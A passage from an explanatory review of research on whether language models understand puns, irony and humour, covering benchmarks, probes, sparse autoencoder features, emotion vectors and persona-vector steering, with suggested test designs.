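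| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97 | 82 | 75 | 88 | 79 | 11 |

On average, the models accepted 79 per cent of the sound-alikes, 71 per cent of the synonyms of the pun word, and just under 60 per cent of the other two kinds. They rejected most of the unrelated sentences, so they weren't labelling everything as a pun.

The models didn't respond to wording alone, although the style explanation predicts high error rates here. GPT-4o accepted 93 per cent of the originals and 43 per cent of the random-word versions. The difference of 50 points is a − b in the grid of four cells described earlier, the effect of removing the joke from its original wording. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 42 points with random words but only 10 with sound-alikes. PunBreak tests whether a model notices that a joke has gone. It has no versions that keep the joke and change the wording, so it can't provide c − d, which would show whether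 the model recognises the same joke in other words.

The sound-alikes are the least fair of the four, because someone who reads "brag gone" may hear "drag on" and take the sentence for a clumsy pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that people disagree about puns, that some broken versions may be accidental puns, and that language experts haven't checked the whole set. But when five native English speakers reviewed a sample of the models' errors, they marked only a few as possible puns.

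The reviewers looked at 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the sentence did not support a meaning the model proposed. In 50, the two words it named were too different to make a pun. For the "wyvern" sentence, one model proposed a play on "wizen", a word that nothing in the sentence suggests.

DeepSeek-R1 made another, more informative error on a broken pun about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be worse than his "octet". It labelled the sentence a pun and gave "bite" as the hidden word. An octet is a group of eight bits, or byte, so R1 appears to have restored the original joke about a byte and a bite. It may have memorised the original, or it may have inferred the intended joke from "octet". Memorisation would favour the style explanation. Inferring the joke would require some representation of how the pun works, even though the label was wrong.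 Zangari and Marcuzzo can't tell which happened, because many of their puns are easy to find online.

The prompt also made a large difference. When GPT-4o was given a definition and examples and had to answer only yes or no, it accepted 74 per cent of the random-word versions. When it also had to name the two words, it accepted 43 per cent. The same change raised Mistral 3's error rate from 83 to 91 per cent. Results from a single prompt may therefore reflect the choice of prompt as much as the model's ability.

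### Breaking the cartographer pun

In the cartographer pun, the pun word and the hidden word are both "projection". For puns of this kind, Zangari and Marcuzzo used a synonym for each meaning. Their method gives four new endings to "The cartographer's marriage fell apart."

| Substitution | New ending | Why the pun fails |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the map meaning | "Too much mapping." | Mapping doesn't explain a divorce |
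| Synonym of the psychological meaning | "Too much blame-shifting." | It explains the divorce but has nothing to do with maps |
| Sound-alike | "Too much confection." | It fits neither maps nor marriage |
| Random word | "Too much gravel." | It fits neither maps nor marriage |

A model that had stored the template of a tradesman, a misfortune and a short explanation might accept all four. Rejecting "gravel" isn't strong evidence of a concept, because a model could reject that version as nonsense. "Blame-shifting" is a better test, since the sentence makes sense and only the joke is missing. The plumber's version has the same advantage, because "projection" still explains the divorce.

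A replacement can make a new pun by accident, as with the accountant's projections. "Too much distortion" is an easily missed pun, since flat maps distort the earth and unhappy couples distort each other's words.

### Puns written for the test

Memory is less of a problem if the puns are new. *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models adapt to new tasks or repeat memorised content. Its benchmark, Phunny, contains 350 puns of a novel type, written by hand to keep models from relying on memorised jokes. The answer to the title's question is "Dogma", a word that begins with "dog" and means something held to be beyond dispute.

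A correct answer to such a question is good evidence that the model can combine a word's form with its meaning in a new case. It is weaker evidence that the model has a concept of humour. A program could find "dogma" without one, by searching for words that start with "dog" and comparing their definitions with the description. The question-and-answer format is also one of the most familiar in joke books. A tester could add questions with no good answer, such as what to call a hamster that is incontrovertibly true, and check whether the model identifies them as unanswerable.

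The project page lists four measures, and people score higher than Phi-4 (14B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) on all of them. Both are small models from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about larger or more recent ones.

Zangari and Marcuzzo also assembled 128 puns, some found on websites, some remembered and some invented, to reduce the risk that models had seen them. GPT-4o's best F1 score was 0.87 on this set and 0.93 on the standard collection. Part of this modest drop may come from the non-puns, which they made by rewriting the puns.

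### Jokes that need outside knowledge

Explaining a pun mostly requires a dictionary and some common sense. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) tested whether models explain other jokes equally well, using 600 jokes in four groups of 150. Two groups were puns, one on words with two meanings and the other on words that sound alike. The other two were popular jokes from Reddit, divided by whether understanding them required knowledge of particular people or events. The study had eight models explain every joke: the larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama models.

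One author scored all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two other people scored a sample of 320, and their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with his in 80.5 per cent of cases. No model explained all four kinds of joke reliably. Puns on one word with two meanings were the easiest. Sound-alike puns were harder, which Loakman and colleagues attribute to models learning from spelling and having only indirect information about sound. The Reddit jokes were harder still. Model size mattered more than joke type. In their regression, the odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times higher for the larger version of a model.

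Needing current knowledge seems to have made topical Reddit jokes only a little harder than non-topical ones. Loakman and colleagues conclude that topical jokes were the hardest, but the regression coefficients for the two types were close (−0.574 for topical and −0.511 for non-topical).

One topical joke claimed that the makers of Tide could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of a new market in teenage snacks. It refers to a craze in 2018 in which teenagers dared one another to eat laundry pods. The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama identified the reference. GPT-4o Mini instead explained that teenagers are messy eaters and so needed more detergent. That explanation connects teenagers, food and detergent, as a resolution of the joke should, but it misses the craze on which the joke depends. This failure isn't evidence that the model only imitates style, because a person who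 had never heard of the craze would miss the joke too. A tester can separate missing knowledge from a failure to understand humour by first asking the model about the event and then scoring only the jokes whose background it knows.

Loakman and colleagues think the models had probably read most of these jokes in training, but seldom with explanations, which were rare in the sample they checked. Their results are therefore better evidence about how well models explain familiar jokes than about how well they handle new ones.

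### Whether one kind of humour helps with another

If a model has a general representation of humour, training it to recognise one kind of joke should help it recognise others. Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025), in *One Joke to Rule them All?*, tested this with four sets of texts, each half humorous and half not: questions about products on Amazon, dad jokes from Reddit, headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* mixed with real ones, and one-liners. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 5,000 examples from one set, then tested them on all four. Before this training, both models scored between 40 and 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

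These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B, the better of the two, in per cent.

| Trained on | Amazon questions | Dad jokes | Headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 91 | 62 | 75 | 72 |
| Dad jokes | 69 | 94 | 68 | 71 |
| Headlines | 65 | 56 | 97 | 62 |
| One-liners | 64 | 51 | 67 | 95 |

The model learned each set almost perfectly, but only part of what it learned carried over to the others. Training on three sets and testing on the fourth improved the results somewhat, to 74 per cent on one-liners and 73 per cent on headlines, but the result on dad jokes was still only 55 per cent.

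Turgeman and colleagues suggest that dad jokes are harder because they combine short stories, puns, irony and cultural references. The difficulty may instead come from how they made the non-jokes. For one-liners, they used news headlines, proverbs and sentences from a general collection of British English, so a model could separate the two groups by genre. For dad jokes, GPT-4 Turbo removed the humour from real jokes with as few changes as possible. "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose" became a question about milk containers that "lack appendages". Of the four datasets, only this one uses edited jokes as its non-jokes, so a model that had learned surface cues from the others would fail on it. Mistral-7B, trained on one-liners, scored 51 per cent on the dad jokes.

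Transfer in the other direction gives more support to the concept explanation. After training on dad jokes, where genre does little to separate jokes from non-jokes, Mistral-7B reached 68 to 71 per cent accuracy on the other three sets. It might have learned to tell human writing from GPT-4 Turbo's, but that wouldn't help with the other sets, whose non-jokes were written by people. Something about humour seems to have carried over, although the model was still wrong about three times in ten.

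A model can have a shared representation of humour and still transfer poorly, because in training it tends to rely on whatever cue separates the examples most easily. If phrasing is enough to reach 95 per cent on one-liners, training does little to make the model use that representation.

### Training on mathematics and explaining cartoons

Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, found a more surprising kind of transfer. Their benchmark, HumorBench, contains about 300 captioned cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest and a cartoon library. A model reads a description of the cartoon and its caption, then explains the joke. For each caption, the researchers listed one to three facts that a correct explanation must include. In one cartoon, a politician tells woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation must mention that people call politicians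 weasels and that the word also means the animal.

GPT-4o checked whether each fact was present and agreed with human experts on 92 per cent of 300 test judgements. It tended to err by passing too much, and passed 15 per cent of the cases that the experts failed. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 87.5 per cent.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training its V3 model to reason, using reinforcement learning on problems in science, mathematics and similar subjects. R1-Zero explained the cartoons clearly better than V3, which scored 72.2 per cent. It did almost as well as R1, which scored 79.8 per cent after further training that also covered other material. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which had extra training only in mathematics and code, also did better than the ordinary Phi-4.

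The comparison shows that reasoning training made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining. V3 could already identify most of the required facts. DeepSeek had pretrained it on a very large body of general text, which almost certainly contained jokes, and R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to understand humour without training on any. To test that, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text without humour.

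HumorBench also contains only captions that work as jokes. To explain the weasel joke, a model has to try connections between politicians and animals until one fits, and reasoning training may make it search more persistently. But the test does not penalise a model for seeing connections where there are none. On PunBreak, where most of the texts have no valid connection, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 90 per cent of the sound-alikes. The same tendency could produce both results, so a tester who asks for explanations should also include broken jokes.

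More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 80.4 to 83.6 per cent when Narad and colleagues allowed it up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, then got worse with larger allowances. Loakman and colleagues found that the distilled versions of R1 explained jokes less well than most of the ordinary models. They suspect that training focused on mathematics and code had led the distilled models to overthink simple puns.

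Researchers can also train a model directly on the steps of understanding a joke. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models to find what is out of place in a cartoon, reinterpret it and choose the caption that resolves it. They report that the ability carried over, without further training, to two other benchmarks with different formats. This suggests that a procedure based on incongruity can work across formats. But the training included articles and guides on caption writing, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the worked examples. The results therefore show that a model can learn such a procedure when taught, but not whether ordinary pretraining produces one.

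### Running the test on a current model

Newer models have surpassed several of these results. LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B scored near chance before training, but GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.90 on the standard puns without a definition or any examples. The weak results of the distilled R1 models don't apply to reasoning models in general, since o3 came first on HumorBench and R1 did better than V3. Models used to do worse than people at ranking *New Yorker* captions by popularity, but the largest model that Vural and colleagues trained scored 76.1 per cent, above the figure for non-experts. Explaining known cartoons is also becoming too easy to separate the best models, because a score of 87.5 per cent leaves little room for measurable improvement when the grader is wrong 8 per cent of the time.

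The error rates on PunBreak are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and may not apply to current ones. Zangari and Marcuzzo have published the set, so the test is easy to repeat. But a newer model may have trained on it, so a tester would need to confirm a good score with new examples.

A suitable test would use newly written puns, each in the four versions from the earlier grid, and people would rate all four. If the error rate is near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 puns and about 7 with 200.

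The tester should also record the probability the model gives to "yes", where the developer makes this available. Zangari and Marcuzzo did so for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, and found that the models were very confident when they called a text a pun but much less confident when they rejected one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the cartographer and 0.70 for the plumber. It answers "yes" both times, so a simple count would record a failure. But if the probability is lower for the broken version of nearly every pun, the model detects the loss of the joke but is biased towards answering "yes".

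Consistent success on new items would rule out memorised jokes and simple templates as explanations. It would not show whether the model used one representation for all the jokes or a separate method for each kind, because both could produce the same answers. To distinguish them, researchers have to examine what the model computes as it processes the text.

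## Looking for humour and irony in a model's activations

Researchers look for humour in a model's activations in two main ways. One is to train a probe on texts labelled as jokes and non-jokes. The other is to use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into many parts without using labels, and then search for a part that responds to jokes. Both need access to the activations, so outsiders can use them on open-weight models but not on most commercial ones.

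### Training a probe

A tester starts with a set of jokes and non-jokes, runs each text through the model and records the activations at one layer. Layers are the successive stages of computation between reading a token and predicting the next one. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12. The tester can take the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text, or average them over all the tokens. Either way, the text becomes a list of numbers *x*, which a linear probe turns into a probability:

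P(joke | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe gives jokes a high probability and other texts a low one. The vector *w* is then a candidate humour direction. The tester checks the probe on texts held back from training and repeats the process at every layer.

Training a linear probe leaves the language model's parameters fixed, so the probe can do little more than detect what the model already represents. This is an advantage over the fine-tuned classifiers in the previous section, because fine-tuning can create an ability that the model lacked.

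Comparing probes across layers helps to separate words from meaning. Before the first layer, the activations contain little beyond each token's identity and position, so a probe that does well there is probably relying on vocabulary. If probes detect reworded jokes only in later layers, the model has computed something from the way the words combine.

Five searches of the research literature found no study that looks for jokes or puns in a model's activations, though one may exist. Sarcasm is also largely unexplored. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on evaluating research into the inner workings of models, lists as open-ended research questions how models represent sarcastic intent and whether they keep the literal and intended meanings separate.

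The nearest result concerns rhetorical questions, which resemble irony in that the speaker isn't doing what the sentence's form suggests. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes could recognise them across datasets with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random rhetorical question above a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper also reports several directions for rhetorical questions. If humour is similar, a direction that detects puns may not detect satire.

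Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, examined sarcasm layer by layer, but with a test that can't isolate it. The method, activation patching, replaces a model's activations on one sentence with those from a slightly different sentence, one layer at a time, to see which replacement changes the result. Hatua measured the result with a sentiment probe on the final layer. For sarcasm, the largest change came in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small (counting from 0). However, the sarcastic pairs changed only the strength of a word, as in "Perfect, amazing weather" and "Perfect, decent weather", and a speaker could mean both sarcastically. Plain swaps such as "abysmal" for "incredible" also had their largest effect in layer 11, so the peak is weak evidence about sarcasm in particular. A better pair would keep "amazing weather" and change the downpour in the sentence to sunshine.

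### Training a sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few parts at a time. The parts are called features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that year. For activations *x*, the autoencoder first computes how active each feature *i* is:

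fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* and *bᵢ* are values that the autoencoder learns. Each feature also has a direction *dᵢ*, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding the directions together, each multiplied by its activity:

x̂ = b₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, so the features left out part of what the model computed.

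At this stage the features have no names. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and usually have a language model write a label from them. They can also calculate which next tokens the feature's direction makes more likely, ignoring the effects of later layers.

### Two irony features in GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, includes a set that Joseph Bloom published for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features at each layer. One feature in layer 1 has a label about the word "irony", and one in layer 8 has a label about satire, humour, sarcasm and irony. Two OpenAI models wrote the labels.

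| | Layer 1 feature | Layer 8 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | "words related to irony" | "words related to satire, humor, sarcasm, and irony" |
| Label by GPT-4o mini | "instances of the word 'irony' and its variations" | "elements of satire and humor in discussions or critiques" |
| Some of the words made most likely | irony, ironic, paradox, twist, ironically | rhetorical, mockery, journalistic, chuckle, understatement, tone, irony |
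| Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.012% | 1.154% |

The layer 1 feature looks like a word detector. It is active on about one token in 8,300, and by layer 1 the model has done little to combine a word with its context. Such a feature would not help in understanding Mary's "Lovely weather", which is ironic but doesn't contain the word.

The layer 8 feature is active on about one token in 87, far more often than words like "irony" and "satire" occur, so it must respond to something broader. That could be ironic writing or writing about irony, such as reviews and political commentary. The labels suggest writing about irony, since one refers to "words related to" satire and the other to "discussions or critiques". The promoted words also suggest this, because a critic describing a sarcastic remark might continue with "rhetorical" or "journalistic", while someone who has just made one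 seldom would. But "chuckle" could follow a joke in a story, and people do sometimes point out the irony of what they have just written. So the feature is more likely to track talk about irony and humour than irony itself, though it may respond to both.

Reading the texts that activate the feature would settle the question better than the labels. A tester should sort these texts by whether the writer is being ironic and, separately, by whether the writer mentions irony. Three new sentences would also help: one in which Mary praises the weather in a downpour, one in which she praises it in sunshine, and one in which a critic praises a novel's irony. A feature for irony should be active only on the downpour sentence, while a feature for talk about irony should be active only on the sentence about the critic.

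### Sarcastic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues give a clearer example of a feature that is active on sarcasm itself, which they labelled "sarcastic praise". One of the texts that activated it most strongly was "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!" In another, the writer asked someone for more of his "amazing market insight". The published excerpts all use words of praise to insult someone, and none mentions sarcasm, so a detector of positive words or of the word "sarcasm" wouldn't explain why these texts activated the feature.

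The feature may still be narrow. All five excerpts mock someone's intelligence or insight, and several read like replies in an online argument. The feature might not respond to Mary's remark about the weather, which doesn't praise anyone. The paper also describes a feature for sycophantic praise, active on lines like "Your wisdom is unquestionable." The published examples can't show whether the model distinguishes this praise from mockery when the wording is the same, because the excerpts differ in wording and the two features come from autoencoders of different sizes. A tester could check by placing the same compliment after a brilliant suggestion and after a stupid one.

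The paper also lists a feature labelled "understanding a hidden or double meaning". The researchers group it with features for spying and sudden unease, so it may respond to characters who realise that something is wrong, though the label could also describe a reader understanding a pun. None of the listed features is labelled as humour, irony or satire in general.

That absence is weak evidence against a concept of humour. The lists cover a small selection of features, mostly chosen for their relevance to safety. Even the full set was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. A model can also represent a concept through a combination of features rather than a single one.

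### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence that a large model has abstract representations of this kind comes from a study of emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion. They then averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *m(e)* is the average for emotion *e* and *m̄* the average across all the emotions, the emotion's vector is

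v(e) = m(e) − m̄

Since every emotion had the same topics, subtracting the overall average should remove most of the topics' effect. Some vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text, enough to explain half the variance, and removed them from the vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts that suggested an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog had died that morning. The vector for the intended emotion generally matched the activations well. The researchers also wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the dose in milligrams ranges from safe to dangerous. The readings changed with the dose. Comparing a joke with a nearly identical text that isn't funny follows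 the same design.

The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to compute an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The emotion vectors therefore hold across different wordings and change the output when they are altered, which are the two conditions humour must meet under the concept explanation.

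The study makes it more plausible that Claude has a similar representation of humour, but doesn't show that it does. Sofroniew and colleagues say their method could extract many other kinds of concept. However, an emotion vector responds to someone's state of mind or to events that would cause it, and a pun can work without anyone in the text feeling anything. So even a vector for amusement might respond to a laughing character and miss a deadpan joke. The word "amusing" is among the five tokens that the "calm" vector makes most likely, but this suggests a relaxed mood more than a joke.

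Irony poses a similar problem. When Mary praises the weather in a downpour, an emotion vector could register her annoyance from the rain alone, without any representation of the thought she is rejecting. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant at a given point in the text and don't, by themselves, persistently track any one character's state. A humour vector of the same kind wouldn't by itself show whether the model is joking.

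To adapt the method, a researcher could have the model write a joke and a serious passage on each topic, then take the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The researcher would need to check the jokes first. If the model repeats a few stock jokes, the resulting vector may represent their format rather than humour, so the researcher should test it on human-written material that includes other formats.

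### Checking a feature's label

A feature's label is a guess that a language model generates from a sample of texts, and different models can generate different labels. Neuronpedia gives a feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 small one label about "social issues and activism" and another about "irony or sarcasm". Sarcastic posts about politics would fit both. A reader who saw only the second label might take the feature as evidence of an irony concept.

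Features from Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, have similar problems. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature labelled as humour or sarcasm in dialogue makes words like "smirk", "blushing" and "jealousy" more likely, according to Neuronpedia, so it may have more to do with characters' reactions in romantic fiction. Another feature, in the older Gemma 2B, has a label about comedy shows, and Neuronpedia's list of words for it includes "comedians" and "jokes", which again suggests talk about comedy.

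A feature's label can also be a poor guide to its effect. Neuronpedia labels one feature in layer 6 of Gemma 2 9B "elements of sarcasm and mockery", but the feature's direction makes "sarcasm", "sarcastic" and "humor" less likely as the next token. The label could still be right, because the feature might respond to sarcasm while the model predicts that the writer won't name it. Later layers may also change the feature's effect.

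A more promising candidate feature is in layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia labels it "humor, wit, sarcasm", and it promotes the words "witty", "quirky" and "sassy". These words describe a manner of writing, so the feature could be active when the model writes wittily or merely when a user asks for wit.

To check a label, a tester should read texts from the whole range of a feature's activity, not only the strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four simple features, and found that the match with the label weakened as activity fell. The tester also needs new texts to measure how often the feature fails to activate on what its label describes, which the researchers found harder. They also gave the model they were studying the opening of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and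 the feature for the bridge was the most active one each time. A similar check would suit sarcasm well because sarcastic praise can survive translation, but it wouldn't suit most puns, which can't.

### Keeping a probe from reading the wrong thing

A probe may use any difference between the two groups of texts, including topic, format and source. For example, in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama 3 models to find passages in Latin sermons that parallel one another in structure and meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, their best probe for the smallest model scored 0.93. But ranking passages only by their distance from the original in the text scored 0.98, and adding the activations barely improved that score. Parallel passages usually stand near each other, so the probe's high score doesn't show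 that the model represented the parallel.

A humour study needs the same kind of comparison. The tester should train a simple classifier on length, punctuation and source alone, and credit the probe only with its improvement over that classifier.

Matched pairs remove many of these cues. In *Can Pre-trained Language Models Understand Chinese Humor?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) built 18,709 pairs in which the same opening leads either to a joke's punchline or to an ordinary ending of similar length. They used the pairs to test classifiers, but the design would also work for a probe. However, people wrote the punchlines and a language model wrote the ordinary endings, so a probe trained on these pairs might learn to recognise machine-written text.

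For puns, a tester can avoid this by using the same openings and endings in both groups:

| | "Too much projection." | "It went down the drain." |
|---|---|---|
| "The cartographer's marriage fell apart." | Joke | No joke |
| "The plumber's marriage fell apart." | No joke | Joke |

Suppose a probe only adds up a score for each word. The two jokes together contain the same words as the two non-jokes, so their total scores are equal, and the probe can't put both jokes above its threshold and both non-jokes below it. A probe that does separate them must use something the model has computed from the combination of profession and ending.

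That could still be association, since "cartographer" and "projection" are related words. The tester should therefore add sentences like "The cartographer redrew the map. It had the wrong projection." The same two words appear, but only one reading makes sense. All versions of a pun should go in the same set, training or test, and at least one format should appear only in the test set. The tester also needs many puns. Templeton and colleagues tried building directions from only one or two positive and negative examples, and couldn't work out what any of the directions represented from the texts that activated them.

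### Finding out whether the model uses it

A probe can pass all these tests and still read something that has no effect on the model's output. McGovern and colleagues found a possible but uncertain example. Llama 3 models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly to rank the sermon passages, far below the probes. However, distance alone could explain the probes' success, and the prompts removed clues about position by listing the candidates in random order. The models may therefore have scored poorly because they lacked the relevant knowledge, rather than because they had it and didn't use it.

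Templeton and colleagues provide better evidence that a model's most active features are not always the ones it uses most. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active feature in turn. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that most affected the answer when switched off. Across this example and another about a character's mood, the correlation between a feature's activity and the effect of switching it off was just 0.12.

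A humour feature may be strongly active on a joke but contribute little to the model's reply. To test this, a researcher can remove the feature while the model explains or completes jokes, then repeat the test with an unrelated feature of similar strength. If only removing the humour feature makes the model worse at these tasks, and serious tasks are unaffected, the model is probably using the feature. The researcher can also add a humour direction to the activations when the text contains no joke.

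## Changing the activations to make a model more humorous or ironic

Steering tests whether a humour direction affects what the model writes, which a probe does not. Researchers add the direction to the model's activations while it answers an ordinary question, then compare the answer with the one it gives without steering. If the steered answers contain more humour, later layers must respond to the direction in a way that produces humour.

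Steering must have this kind of effect if the model's humour comes from an internal concept, but it could also have it if the humour is imitated style. For example, adding a direction for exclamation marks and a chatty tone would make answers look more humorous, so the tester has to examine what the steering adds. The tester also still needs the removal test from the previous section, because adding a direction can't show whether the model relies on it when it jokes without steering.

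### Computing a direction and adding it

The usual method is difference in means. The tester collects a set T of humorous answers and a set N of serious ones, and averages the activations at one layer over each answer *x* to get h(x). The direction is the average for the humorous answers minus the average for the serious ones:

v = (1/|T|) Σ_(x in T) h(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_(x in N) h(x)

Here |T| and |N| are the numbers of answers in the two sets. While the model writes, the tester replaces the activations *h* at each token with

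h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive value should make the answer more humorous, and a negative value less.

Real activations have thousands of values, but three are enough for a made-up example with two questions:

| | Humorous answer | Serious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Question 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 1) |
| Average | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

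Subtracting the averages gives v = (2, −1, 0). The third value varies between the humorous answers, but its average is the same in both columns, so the third entry of v is 0. If the activations at some token are (1, 2, 3), they become (2, 1.5, 3) with α = 0.5 and (0, 2.5, 3) with α = −0.5.

The subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. If the humorous answers are also more cheerful or contain more exclamation marks, the direction will include those differences too.

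### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and others (not the group that studied Chinese humour) introduced a standard way to compute such directions, which they call persona vectors, for character traits. The procedure needs only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps and applies them to humour and five other traits.

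The researcher starts with five pairs of system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. For humour, one prompt tells the model to respond like a stand-up comedian trying to get laughs, and the other tells it to respond as a professional who only provides information. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts. The researcher averages the activations over each answer, then subtracts the average for the serious answers from the average for the humorous ones. This gives one candidate direction per layer, and the researcher keeps the one that steers the model most strongly.

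Because both sets of answers respond to the same questions, most differences in topic cancel. The direction still contains everything that changes when the model is instructed to be funny. That may include a representation of what makes a joke work, but it also includes a comedian's tone and the fact that the model is playing a character. Similarly, the direction for another trait, "passionate", probably contains a preference for exclamation marks, because one of its prompts permits them and the paired prompt forbids them.

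### The best detector was not always the best lever

In an earlier study, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) compared detecting humour with steering it. They did the same for truthfulness, appropriateness, creativity and quality. Their humour examples came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which people had labelled the assistant's replies. They trained three kinds of linear probe, one of which used difference in means, on the replies with the most extreme labels. They then steered with each probe's direction and scored the results for the presence of the concept and loss of fluency. The models were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each in a pretrained and an assistant version.

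Steering worked easily for truthfulness, only after extensive tuning for humour, and not at all for appropriateness. The researchers defined appropriateness as complying with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, but steering did not separate this from compliance in general. A humour direction could go wrong in the same way, by changing how cheerful or informal a reply is.

The most accurate probe was not always the best for steering, although earlier work on truthfulness had suggested it would be. This makes sense if a probe can use cues that accompany humour but don't affect later layers. Von Rütte and colleagues caution that a high detection score for humour doesn't mean that a model's replies are funnier.

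The main detection tests used only the first 16 tokens of each reply. Many jokes haven't reached the punchline by then, so a probe could score well just by detecting a playful opening. Changing the activations also requires tuning. If a researcher tries many layers and strengths and reports the best combination, some of its apparent success may be luck, so the final test should use questions that weren't used for tuning.

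### Three attention heads for six characters

Researchers usually add persona vectors to the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. In each layer, several attention heads first add information from other tokens, then a component called an MLP processes each token separately and adds its result. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream also amplifies information unrelated to the trait, so they looked for the components where the trait first appears.

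The study covered six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects to fail. The prompts for the first four came from the published materials of Chen and others. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both open-weight assistants. In each model, the direction for a trait shifted abruptly after the attention step of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. Adding the direction to that step's output also strongly increased the trait, while adding it in most other places had little effect.

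The output of an attention step is the sum of what its heads contribute, so the researchers could divide the direction into one part per head:

v = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_H

Izawa and colleagues scored head *i* by the dot product sᵢ = vᵢ · v, which is large when the head contributes a lot in the direction of the total. Three heads stood out in each model, and the researchers call them Style Modulation Heads.

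To measure the effects, they used 20 new questions and a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. They then estimated how high the average trait score could go while coherence stayed at 80 or above. They report two versions of this figure, and the table uses the one with lower values for humour. The model always had neutral instructions, so the steering had to produce the trait.

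| Trait added | Qwen, residual stream | Qwen, three heads | Llama, residual stream | Llama, three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 10.7 | 40.8 | 5.5 | 47.1 |
| Passionate | 90.0 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| Sycophantic | 9.6 | 31.5 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Hallucinating | 26.0 | 59.8 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| Loser | 3.6 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 23.2 |
| Evil | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |

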